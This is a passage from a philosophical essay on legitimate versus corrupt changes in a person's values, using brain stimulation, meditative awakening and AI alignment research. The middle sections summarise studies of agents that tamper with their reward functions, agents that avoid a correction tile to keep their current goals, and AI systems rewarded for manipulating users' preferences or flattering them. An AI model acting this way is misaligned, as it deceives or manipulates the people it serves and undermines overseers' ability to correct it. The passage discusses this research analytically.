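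The same reader then considered other rules. A change might be illegitimate if something physically rearranges the brain, as heroin or an iron rod through the skull does. Antidepressants also act on the brain, so the difference might be that people take them voluntarily. But someone might voluntarily take a pill that cures most people's depression and gives him schizophrenia.

In his last example, Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1 percent more like a mass murderer. Gandhi might reasonably take one. He is then slightly more willing to take the next, and after thirty pills he has thirty million dollars and has gone 30 percent of the way. He can refuse at every step, but each pill weakens the character that would make him refuse. He could sign a legal agreement beforehand to limit himself to one pill, but his later self might object, and enforcing the agreement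 would mean overruling the person who now makes the choice. The reader admitted he did not know whether that would be legitimate.

Another commenter argued that a change could be acceptable even if nobody could steer it. He imagined a hanging bridge where stopping halfway risks injury. If a person would approve of crossing, both now and after learning all the relevant facts, the danger of stopping seems a poor reason not to cross.

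Ammann thought this was a strong point, and agreed that people sometimes do better by committing themselves for a while. But she doubted that there is a single answer to what someone would want if they knew more, since there might be several such idealised selves, and nobody can consult them anyway. She accepted that her criterion has "limited ambition". It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow secured a legitimate process for each person. She preferred to lose some good changes because she thought giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

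This is a sensible rule for deciding what people may do to one another, especially when nobody can reliably check the results. But because it forbids some good changes as a precaution, we cannot conclude that a change was bad just because the rule forbids it.

### A choice between two wards

Deep brain stimulation, in which a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain, gives doctors unusual control over some evaluative changes. When they turn the current down, the patient's mood or judgement often changes soon afterwards. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens and colleagues describe a 62-year-old man who had received the treatment three years earlier for advanced Parkinson's disease. The current let him move but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help.

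When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward in a manic state but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. The doctors considered him competent to make this choice while the stimulation was off, and in that condition he chose the psychiatric ward. He was then legally committed, as he wished.

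The doctors could reverse the change by turning the current down again. But although the man could competently decide to enter the manic state, he could not competently decide to leave once he was in it. Someone else would have to bring him out before asking him what he wanted. A switch therefore doesn't make a change fully reversible if the change removes the judgement needed to use the switch.

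Philosophers interpret his decision differently. According to Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Kraemer thinks it had more to do with authenticity, while Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such readings somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer relies on one patient's testimony.

On either reading, the man's consent doesn't make his manic evaluations accurate. He had an excellent reason to accept mania, because he would otherwise have been bedridden. But someone who feels magnificent while his debts mount is wrong about how his life is going, even if he was right to accept that error so that he could walk.

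### "A little happier"

In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a patient who faced no such dilemma. He was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and his electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the battery needed changing, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, and the patient rated his happiness and anxiety out of 10 at each one.

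Nautilus reports that at 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts, they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, where both ratings were roughly normal and the battery would last longer.

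The next day, before going home, the patient asked to be a "little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that a person should leave room for moods to move both ways, so that good events can still feel good. The patient gave in, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

This change was very easy to undo and to steer. A doctor raised the patient's voltage in small steps, and at 5 volts the patient could still tell that it had gone too far and say so. When he asked for a higher voltage, his setting left his mood about normal, so there is little reason to think that the current had taken away his capacity to choose. He needed a doctor to change the setting, but he met every other requirement.

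Yet at 4 volts his happiness was 10 out of 10, though nothing had happened in the consulting room to warrant it. Some of the improvement was probably a correction, because an anxiety disorder produces anxiety out of proportion to any threat. Raising his happiness from 2 to a normal level may have removed a mismatch between his feelings and his circumstances, but raising it to 10 created a new one. The same dial produced both changes, and they were equally easy to reverse.

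### What people who have been in both states can tell us

Within one appointment, this patient had felt several levels of happiness that most people have never felt. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people with such experience are the best judges of which pleasure is more desirable. If all or almost all of those who are well acquainted with two pleasures prefer one of them, that one is more desirable. Mill wrote that if a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates, it is because they know only their own side of the question. By this argument, meditators who remember ordinary life can compare it with awakening better than sceptics who have never awakened.

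But Mill's competent judges must still be able to enjoy both pleasures. He thought that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost their capacity for the higher ones first. A meditator who remembers grieving but can no longer grieve might have the same problem. The judges also decide which pleasure is more worth having, not whether a feeling fits its situation. Every patient who had tried both 3 and 4 volts might prefer 4, and the happiness would be just as unmerited.

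Because a brain stimulator can be switched on and off, doctors can question the same patient in both states. Meier and D'Sa recommend doing this when the patient faces a medical decision. Their invented example is Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she rejects a long operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels confident and wants the operation. She understands her options equally well each time, so doctors can't choose between her two answers by testing her capacity to decide.

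Ruth's doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer, or her earliest. They could look for a treatment she would accept both with the stimulator on and with it off. They could also write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Meier and D'Sa think this last method would give the most detailed picture, but Ruth may still disagree with herself after reading both sets of reasons in each state. She is always in one state or the other, so she can't judge between them from a neutral position.

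The switch also does not restore her exactly as she was. She remembers what happened while it was in the other position, and those memories can affect her answer. The electrodes may leave permanent scars, and Meier and D'Sa warn that effects that are reversible at first might become permanent after long stimulation. Nobody knows how long that would take, and it could happen while she is still deciding whether to go back.

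### The people who lost it

We can rarely question an awakened person in both the ordinary and the awakened state, because people can't switch between them at will. Martin reports that some participants who had been in several locations, or forms of PNSE, said they could choose among them, but the choice didn't include returning to ordinary life. Many participants also had little chance to steer the original change, since it happened instantly in about 70 percent of them and some didn't notice it for weeks, months or years. The speed may depend on how the change is brought about, because in a later study that used a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology, about 70 percent changed gradually.

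Almost all participants said they would not want to go back to an earlier way of experiencing life. This evidence is weaker because their preferences changed as they moved along the continuum. They tended to regard their current location as ideal, even if they had argued for a different one while they were in it. This was also true of some people who moved forward and then back again. They could explain why they would once have ranked a later location higher and why they now preferred their current one.

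If someone calls Location 2 the best while in Location 2 and Location 3 the best while in Location 3, at least one of those rankings is wrong. A harmless explanation is that these people were content, and contented people rarely wish to be elsewhere, but that would not make both rankings correct. Mill needed his judges to reach a stable verdict, and these people's verdicts depended on where they were when Martin asked.

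People who have lost PNSE have lived before, during and after it. Martin came across 17 people who said they had lost it, after anything from just over a year to 23 years. Three lost it through brain injury or illness, nine lost it during extreme stress, and the other five could not point to any particular event. One woman had been in PNSE for five years when her father died, her son fell gravely ill and her husband left her. She said she kept her usual equanimity through all this until the condition ended.

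Her testimony could have been valuable. She might have looked back on her calm as a mercy, or as a failure to take in what was happening to her family. But Martin did not interview the 17 in full, because they no longer met the conditions for his study, and he does not report what they thought of their former state. Even full interviews would have left room for doubt, since a contemplative could say that these people had gone back to judging by the distorted standards of ordinary life.

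If their accounts are accurate, the 17 show that PNSE can end. Most of Martin's participants believed that it couldn't. When he told them about people who had lost it, they often answered that those people had probably never fully had it, a reply that would let them dismiss any counterexample. But none of the 17 is reported to have left PNSE on purpose, and losing it through illness doesn't show that a person can end it at will.

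### Whether jhana compels

Jhana makes the comparison much easier because meditators enter and leave it many times and can describe it from outside. Their reports suggest that the bliss is not compulsive and that, unlike the woman with the dial, they can bring themselves to stop. Nick Cammarata told readers of a blog post about him that after he learned to reach jhana, he ate more healthily and mostly gave up desserts, because he already had enough pleasure. At one point he let himself have dessert only after a little jhana, and by then he usually no longer craved it. He also stopped drinking and taking recreational drugs.

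Another practitioner in the same discussion compared the first jhana to the drug MDMA, but did not practise it regularly. A third, who had reached it several times, said his chance of reaching it was close to zero if he chased the desire for it, or even tried to suppress that desire. This might explain why the bliss isn't compulsive. On this account, wanting jhana badly is enough to prevent it, whereas a rat that presses a lever for electrical stimulation gets the current however badly it wants it.

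These reports come from a few enthusiasts and have other possible explanations. Cammarata was 27 at the time, and one reader observed that people often change their habits around 30 anyway. Another suggested comparing how often people have sex, take drugs or eat dessert before and after they learn jhana. A more direct test of compulsion would be to ask regular practitioners to give up jhana for a month, and see how many managed and how hard they found it.

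One experienced meditator advised waiting for some time after a session before making any decisions. This is a good use of reversibility, because the meditator can return to an ordinary state of mind and check whatever seemed obvious during the bliss. Waiting doesn't settle whether the bliss was merited while it lasted.

### Reading, grief and opioids

Many legitimate changes are very hard to undo. An adult who learns to read can't look at an insulting sign and see only shapes, so the sign can now hurt her in a way it couldn't before. She can't unlearn reading short of brain damage, and she probably couldn't have stopped the last stages of learning by willpower. Nobody would call her new reaction to the insult corrupt for either reason.

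The end of grief is similar. Six years after her husband's death, a widow may find that she can think of him with affection and no anguish. She can't bring the anguish back at will, and she didn't control how quickly it faded. If a legitimate change had to be reversible, she would have to count her recovery as corruption. Whether six years is too soon depends on how much grief the death merits, not on whether she could grieve again if she chose.

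An opioid high, by contrast, wears off within hours. A man who learns during it that his flat has burned down may feel warm and contented about the news. His contentment doesn't fit the news, even though he will be horrified by the evening. So reversibility isn't sufficient for legitimacy either. The drug alone doesn't determine whether a change is legitimate, since, as Meier and D'Sa point out, an opioid that confuses one patient can relieve another's severe pain enough for him to make a competent decision.

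Reversibility also can't show which of two states is the distorted one. The neurologist Helen Mayberg's first patient to receive brain stimulation for severe depression felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. According to Nautilus, it vanished as soon as the current stopped. A sceptic could call the calm an artefact of the current. Mayberg would say the current had removed something that was bothering the patient, in which case the return to depression was a return to error. Both explanations are consistent with the calm ending when the current stopped.

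### What a way back is worth

Reversibility can greatly reduce the harm if a change turns out to be corrupt, but it doesn't show that the change is legitimate. Suppose a woman with forty years left to live is considering a practice that she thinks has a 10 percent chance of corrupting her evaluations. If the change is permanent, she should expect to lose 4 years to corruption (10 percent of 40). If she would certainly notice any corruption and reverse it after a year, the chance of corruption is still 10 percent, but the expected loss falls to 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

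Most of the benefit depends on her noticing and choosing to return. If the chance of that is even, the expected loss is 10 percent of the average of 1 and 40 years, or about 2 years. If corruption would leave her too contented to think of returning, the expected loss is 4 years again, the same as if there were no way back. So a change that ends by itself, as the effects of a jhana session or an opioid dose do, is often safer than one that lasts until the person decides to end it.

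Being able to stop partway reduces the risk in the same way, if the person can learn something about the later stages from the early ones. Daniel could learn a lot about jazz from his third concert, but someone midway through a long retreat may learn much less about awakening, particularly if it arrives all at once.

Awakening does badly on all these measures. There is no known way to reverse it, it often happens too suddenly to steer, and nearly everyone who reaches it is glad to stay. Anyone considering it therefore has good reason to resolve their doubts before they start, since they may be unable or unwilling to act on them later.

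## Would the earlier self approve?

Later endorsement, a person's approval of a change after undergoing it, is too easy to get. Nearly everyone who reaches awakening is glad of it, but the man whose electrode makes him delighted with his own bankruptcy will also approve of the electrode. Suppose that 95 percent of people approve of the change in both groups, those with a pleasant corruption and those who have learned to see things more accurately. Then a person's approval is no evidence of which group they belong to.

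Later disapproval is better evidence. The pain patient who begged her family to restrict her access to the dial was condemning something that gave her intense pleasure, so she probably had a good reason.

Prior endorsement looks more promising because the change has not yet affected the person judging it. A year before his operation, the bankrupt man would have been appalled to hear how cheerfully he would lose his savings, so his change fails the test. Therapy for a terror of spiders passes, because a woman who has that terror usually wants to be rid of it. Contemplatives recruit beginners by offering the reduced suffering they already want, though contemplatives may object that craving had already corrupted the earlier self.

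### An agent that keeps its present goal

AI research has a formal version of the same idea. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can rewrite their own reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a reward. A standard agent tries to maximize the total reward it expects to receive. Whichever function is installed at the time calculates each reward, so the agent has a reason to install one that gives higher rewards.

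The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent still predicts what would happen under each plan, but it scores every prediction with the reward function it has now. If a plan includes switching next week to a reward function that gives higher scores, the agent ignores those higher scores.

Their example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock is worth +1 or −1, another does the same for diamonds, and the agent can flip either setting by stepping on a tile. At the start, rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1. A standard agent flips the diamond setting and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. An agent that judges by its present reward function gains nothing from the flip, because by that function a delivered diamond still counts as −1. Likewise,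 if the bankrupt man had judged the electrode only by whether it would pay his debts, he would have had no reason to want it.

The result depends on several assumptions that often don't hold for people. One is that an agent's reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other agents can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Similarly, a man might try to acquire a sincere faith because his fiancée's family would notice if he were pretending. Another assumption is that the function scores only states of the world, but people also care what kind of person they will become.

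The remedy also takes the present goal as given. If a man wants only to feel wonderful, the electrode serves that goal very well, and he will approve of it as much before the operation as afterwards. Prior endorsement therefore can't be sufficient for legitimacy. It protects people from wireheading only if they already care about something besides how they feel.

It can also protect a mistake. The designers in the example wanted diamonds, but the agent starts out collecting rocks, and its settings are corrected only if it passes a tile that represents the user. An agent that foresees how its later goals will affect its later actions has a reason to preserve its present goals, so it avoids the tile and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would keep its present goals. This agent has no reason to avoid the tile, so it gets corrected and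 collects diamonds. They say the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it. Someone who refuses to read anything that might change his mind similarly protects his present views from good arguments as well as from propaganda.

### Two selves and ten years

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should do for someone whose preferences it can change. In their model, a person can be in different "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, so the same person may score the same action differently in different states. A state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change the person's state as well as the world.

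The model applies equally well to a woman with ten years to live who is considering a permanent change in herself. Her earlier self values ordinary life at 5 a year and the changed life at 3. Her changed self would value ordinary life at 2 and the changed life at 9. For simplicity, the change would happen at once.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for such cases. Under the *initial* objective, her starting self scores all ten years. Under the *final* objective, her final self scores them all, including the years before that self existed. Under the *real-time* objective, the self living through each year scores it. *Unambiguous desirability* is stricter because it requires every self she could become to rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing.

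| Rule | Ordinary life | Changed life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 3 = 30 | Refuse |
| Final | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 9 = 90 | Accept |
| Real-time | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 9 = 90 | Accept |
| Unambiguous desirability | Earlier self: 50; changed self: 20 | Earlier self: 30; changed self: 90 | Refuse |

The final and real-time objectives give different results if the change takes time. Suppose she has to live the changed life for seven years before her evaluations change. By the real-time objective, those years are worth 7 × 3 = 21 and the remaining three are worth 3 × 9 = 27. The total is 48, so she should refuse. By the final objective, the changed life is still worth 90, because her last self gives all ten years a 9.

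Both objectives reward an AI system for changing the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. His original self scores an exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. The system's total score becomes positive at the third exposure under the real-time objective, and at the first under the final objective. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, which rewards flattery and anything else that wins them over.

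Under both the initial objective and unambiguous desirability, the woman's earlier self can veto the change. But her refusal depends on her rating of 3 for the changed life, which may be a poor estimate. Suppose she spends a month with people who have changed and learns that they are still good company and still look after their parents, both of which she values. If that raises her rating from 3 to 6, the changed life scores 60 against 50 under the initial objective. The changed self's ratings stay the same, so she should now accept under all four rules. Prior endorsement is most useful in cases like this, where she can become better informed without becoming her later self.

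### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the initial objective rewards it for keeping him one. If he changed his mind, the system would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because each time he would sincerely give the same answer.

Nothing in Bob's scores identifies his starting point as corrupt, though calling it corrupt would deal with his case. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. The same scores could describe a boy who hates piano lessons but would love them once he could play. People approve of one change and not the other because of their views on pianos and conspiracy theories, which don't come from either self's approval.

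Following the initial objective can also make someone miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Part Two of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he is a poet he will hate it and score each further period at −10. By the initial objective, the assistant should still turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him for the rest of his life, because that is what the young Derek wanted.

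Derek's case is difficult because his ambition was not silly. Many people are right to finish a marathon or a doctorate that they hate halfway through. But if Derek has wanted to stop for twenty years, it seems perverse to hold him to the life he approved of at nineteen, because his later self has to live it.

One compromise is to consult the selves that a person would have become anyway. Carroll and colleagues include a rule that scores each year by the reward functions the person would probably have had without the AI system's influence. Under this rule, a woman of twenty-five considering a long retreat would ask what she would think of it at thirty-five if she had stayed at home. This allows her evaluations to mature, but it leaves no room for improving them beyond where they would have drifted. They could also drift for the worse, since people can become bitter without the system's influence.

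Unambiguous desirability avoids both Bob's conversion and Derek's misery, but it forbids a great deal. An option fails if even one self prefers doing nothing, so doing nothing always passes, and often no other option does. Suppose the woman with ten years left could also become a disillusioned former meditator who values ordinary life at 5 and the changed life at 4. The changed life then fails even after her month of research, because this third self scores it at 40 and ordinary life at 50. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

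### Valuing what one has never felt

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices the earlier self can't assign a value to the outcome. She imagines someone who can become a vampire. All their friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but they also say that a human can't understand what it is like. A person who has never had such an experience can't work out its value by imagining it, and if it will also change what they care about, they can't assume that their present preferences will be the ones that matter. Paul thinks having a first child is like this.

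Vampires, like the awakened, tell an inquirer how much they value their new lives, which is the 9 in the ten-year example. The earlier self needs her own valuation of the changed life, and if Paul is right, she can't work it out by asking how that life would feel. If she can say only that it lies somewhere between 1 and 8 a year, ten years of it would be worth between 10 and 80 to her. Ordinary life is worth 50, so she can't tell whether she approves.

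Paul allows that people can rule out some experiences, such as being eaten by a shark, without having had them. So the earlier self's ignorance is only partial, and it matters most when the case depends on how the new life feels. Someone can decide against a practice because it would make her forget to collect her children, even if she has no idea what the practice is like. When the feeling is what matters, Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life and the new self are like. A curious person may say yes, but her curiosity isn't evidence that what she discovers will be good.

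Agnes Callard's account of proleptic reasons fits Daniel's attempts to like jazz. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people can work towards a value they only partly grasp, so they don't have to leap from one set of values to another. A student in a music appreciation class, for example, may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. She already sees that the music is worth more than that, but not well enough to stay awake for the music alone. As she listens, she grasps more of its value and needs less chocolate. She never has to judge the value of full appreciation from the standpoint of someone who has none.

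Many meditators could describe their practice this way. A beginner who notices that an itch bothers her less when she watches it closely has a small sample of what her teacher is describing, and she can use it to decide whether to continue. The sample is useful only if it resembles the full change. Most of Martin's participants changed suddenly, so they had little chance to aspire to the new condition gradually.

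Callard thinks that an aspirant's efforts make sense in light of the value she is trying to reach, and that she defers to the person she hopes to become. A sceptic can also reply that this is how people learn if the value is real, but that otherwise the aspirant has only trained herself to admire something worthless. The process may still have felt like growing understanding throughout, just as a first dose of heroin gives someone a partial grasp of what addicts see in it.

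### Giving several selves a vote

If neither the earlier self nor the later one should decide alone, they might share the decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose using a weighted average of the values held by their past, present and future selves.

Parfit had already questioned why the boundary between people should matter so much more than the boundary between times. A purely self-interested person gives other people's aims no weight in their own right but treats every part of her own life as equally important. A moralist can ask why she ignores other people, and someone who acts only on present aims can ask why she should serve aims she doesn't have yet. Pettigrew's weights let her give her future self some weight, but less than her present self.

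In a simplified version of the ten-year example, ordinary life scores 5 a year, since the woman goes on valuing it at 5. The earlier self values the changed life at 3 and the later self values it at 9, so it scores 3w + 9(1 − w), where w is the earlier self's share of the vote. With equal votes, the score is 6, so she should accept the change. The two lives tie at w = 2/3, and above that she should refuse.

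Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom to choose the weights, which suits someone choosing between two careers but is a problem for detecting corruption. Suppose a man rates his ordinary life at 5 a year and life with an electrode at 0, but the electrode would make him rate that life at 30. Even if his earlier self gets 80 percent of the weight, the electrode scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6 and beats ordinary life. He could reply that the wired self's 30 isn't on the same scale as his 5, or that the wired self should get no weight. Both replies may be right. But to give the wired self no weight, he has to judge its evaluations worthless, so he must have recognised the corruption before applying the weights.

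### Approving of the result, the facts or the method

People who ask whether an earlier self would approve may mean approval of the new value or of the process that produced it. Before Elsa joined the cult that made her love jazz, she might have been happy to learn that she would end up loving it, but she would not have agreed to the drugs and psychological pressure. Daniel approved of the process, which was listening to records for several weeks, without knowing whether he would ever like them.

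Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles only part of this. Its reward functions score actions and states of the world, so they can't directly represent a preference about how one reward function should replace another. A person might well have such a preference, accepting any conclusion she reached by argument but refusing the same conclusion from a pill. Requiring that she approve of the method is close to Ammann's requirement that she be able to correct course, but weaker, because people can knowingly agree to something they won't be able to stop, such as surgery.

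Approval based on full information deals with cases where the earlier self was misled. The man whose antidepressant gave him schizophrenia, for example, had approved of a result he didn't get. But it is hard to decide how much information to give and how to give it. A doctor could describe the effects of an electrode in a leaflet, or let the patient feel 4 volts for an afternoon. The patient would learn more from the afternoon, but the stimulation itself may make him want 4 volts, just as permanent stimulation would. His approval would then be partly later endorsement.

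The Parkinson's patient who chose the psychiatric ward comes as close as anyone to giving all three kinds of approval, yet his evaluations while manic were inaccurate. Prior endorsement of a change is very good evidence that nobody imposed it, but much weaker evidence that the new evaluations are correct, because people can have excellent reasons to accept incorrect evaluations.

### Which earlier self?

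The test also assumes that the earlier self has a settled opinion. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

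When people saw the same pair of patients again, they departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured one patient and less consistent when the considerations conflicted. People who weighed more factors were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to answer, though to a lesser extent. This casts some doubt on the idea that a careful earlier self will give a more reliable verdict, since a decision about awakening involves many considerations on each side and people would probably think about it for a long time.

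Asking the same question repeatedly can reduce the noise. Suppose a woman would give her usual answer 80 percent of the time, independently each time she is asked. If a friend asks her once, he has a 20 percent chance of hearing the unusual answer. If he asks on five separate days and goes by the majority, the chance falls to about 6 percent. So anyone considering a drastic change should at least want it on most days of an ordinary month.

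But a majority vote treats every departure as an error, and some people do change their minds. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants came to rely more on the single factor they considered most important. The last session may show their considered view, if they were working out what they thought, or the first may be a better guide, if they had grown tired of comparing kidney patients. The record of choices fits either explanation, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

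The participants were laypeople answering hypothetical questions, and their answers wavered within days. The study did not measure how much a person's deepest values shift over ten years, which could be less or much more. It does show that the choice of "earlier self" can be rather arbitrary. If a man would have approved of a retreat on Monday and refused it on Thursday, both a sceptic and an enthusiast can find an earlier self who agrees with them.

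### Gandhi and the sixth pill

A long change passes through many selves, and each can approve of the next step without any of them approving of the whole change. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) gives an example that one of Ammann's readers used against her. Gandhi might repeatedly accept a million dollars to take a pill that removes 1 percent of his pacifism, but he would refuse the same money for a single pill that made him an unstoppable killer.

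Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would accept five pills, since he could still trust himself at 95 percent of his old pacifism. But 95-percent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90. If each Gandhi tolerates a successor who is 5 points less pacifist, none of them ever refuses a pill, and the last one is violent.

Whether this series passes depends on who has to approve. All the pills are legitimate if each self only has to approve of the next, but the pills after the fifth fail if the original self has to approve of the final result. The second test is clearly better for Gandhi. He could limit himself to five pills by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that holds because the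 person has committed to it in advance. Gandhi could also foresee the whole series, treat the first pill as a decision about all of them, and refuse it, but he would then give up five million dollars that he could have taken safely.

Awakening may have a similar structure, since practitioners describe it as a series of stages. Someone at each stage might well welcome the next, even though the beginner would have recoiled from the final one. But growing up is like this too. A six-year-old might be horrified to hear that she will one day find her toys dull and enjoy talking about kitchens, although she will probably be content with each year's changes as they come. If the original self's approval were always required, she could never outgrow her toys.

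### Judging from the end

The most direct way to avoid lock-in is to let the last self judge after all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should regulate that influence instead of trying to serve preferences as they stand. They reject unambiguous desirability because doing nothing always satisfies it. One of their own requirements is "reflective endorsement", which means that when the person looks back over the whole path from a chosen end point, their dissatisfaction with it must stay below a set limit. The person counts as dissatisfied if they think some readily available alternative would have been better.

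This test correctly rejects Derek's path, because a decade into his career as a poet he would wish he had done something else. It also allows the child to outgrow her toys. But the wired bankrupt fully passes, because he can't think of any alternative he would have preferred.

Kanwal and Tran add four requirements to endorsement, two of which might rule out the man's electrode. One forbids a system to increase a person's factual errors. That would rule out an electrode that made him forget his debts, but not one that left him fully informed and delighted. The other limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been. This would probably rule out the electrode, and it would also stop Gandhi, because it measures change from a fixed baseline instead of from his preferences before the most recent pill.

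But a limit on distance doesn't distinguish between directions of change. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and that a large intervention may be justified where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Without such exceptions, any limit tight enough to exclude the electrode might also exclude awakening, and if it applied to people's own choices as well as to AI systems, it might exclude having a baby.

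## Do the new reactions fit the facts better?

Fittingness concerns the direction of an evaluative change, while a limit on distance restricts only its size. By this criterion, therapy that cures a man's terror of harmless dogs makes his reactions more accurate, while an electrode that makes him delighted about going bankrupt makes them less accurate.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson set out an influential account of fittingness in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000). On their account, an emotion presents its object as having some feature that matters. Envy, for example, presents a rival's good fortune as bad for the person who lacks it. The emotion is fitting if the object has that feature and the emotion's strength is in proportion to it. A novelist's envy of a rival's prize is unfitting if the rival didn't win, and out of proportion if she loses sleep over a £10 book token.

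### Fitting, useful and kind

The moralistic fallacy is to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. D'Arms gives examples in an interview, Scarantino's *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016). If somebody makes a cutting joke about a friend, loyalty may require anger instead of amusement, but the joke may still be funny. Someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound should try not to feel disgust, for his sake, but the wound is no less disgusting. The costs and benefits of an attitude don't show whether it is fitting either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* notes that wanting happiness might make people less likely to get it. That would be a reason not to want it, but happiness would be just as desirable.

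Both sides in the dispute about awakening can easily make this mistake. A contemplative might argue that anger harms the angry person and must therefore rest on an error. A sceptic might argue that a good father would be distraught at his son's death, so a calm father must have misjudged it. Neither conclusion follows. Vida Yao explains that a spouse's death would still be a sorrow even if someone had a duty not to grieve, although she argues that some moral assessments of emotions are not fallacious. Virtuous people also do not fear everything fearsome, as a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, notes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, so a saint's calm is poor evidence that there was nothing to fear.

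D'Arms also distinguishes regulating emotions for their usefulness from regulating them by values. A man might try to feel less shame because shame is unpleasant, or because he has decided that what he did wasn't shameful. The second attempt can still go wrong if that judgment is mistaken. D'Arms compares it to a cooling system that holds a room at exactly the temperature on the dial when the dial is set wrong. People who take up meditation to suffer less are regulating their emotions for usefulness. Their emotions may also become more accurate, but showing that takes separate evidence.

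### The test in four steps

Applied to a change in someone's evaluative responses, the criterion becomes a short procedure.

1. Name the reaction that changed.
2. State what the reaction presents as true of its object.
3. Check whether that is true.
4. Ask whether the reaction changed because the person corrected a mistake.

Suppose a woman feels guilty about a crash in which her friend died, as though she had done something wrong. The police then establish that a drunk driver hit her car while she was waiting at a red light. She had done nothing wrong, so her guilt didn't fit the facts. If it fades as she takes in what they found, the change passes all four steps.

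If she loses the guilt by taking a sedative instead, her reaction to the crash is just as accurate. If corruption is defined as a mismatch, whatever its cause, her lack of guilt is not corrupt. But the sedative would also have removed her guilt if she had been drunk herself. The last step therefore matters mainly for predicting her other reactions. Someone who has learned that she wasn't to blame will still feel guilty when she is, whereas someone on a sedative may not.

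The second step is often the hardest. Martin reports that participants who had worried about global warming before entering persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE) often kept worrying about it, while feeling that everything was "fundamentally okay". If that feeling presents the climate as being in good order, it is false. It might instead present the participants' own minds as being at peace, which could well be true. Or it might be a mood that isn't about anything, as cheerfulness on a sunny morning may not be. A mood like that can't be unfitting, so the test can't be used to assess it.

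### The argument that suffering rests on a mistake

Many contemplatives claim that awakening would pass the test because it corrects an error about the self. The classic source is the *Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta*, a discourse on not-self in the Pali canon. In it, the Buddha divides a person into body, feeling, perception, mental formations such as intentions, and consciousness. If the body were a self, he says, it would not lead to affliction, and its owner could tell it how to be. He then asks his listeners whether the body is permanent, and whether it makes sense to regard something impermanent as "mine" or "my self". They answer no to both, and he repeats the questions for the other four.

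Another discourse, the *Alagaddūpama Sutta*, extends this to possessions. The Buddha tells his monks that they may keep any possession that would last for ever, but when he asks whether they can see one, they can't. He also describes a man who laments losing something.

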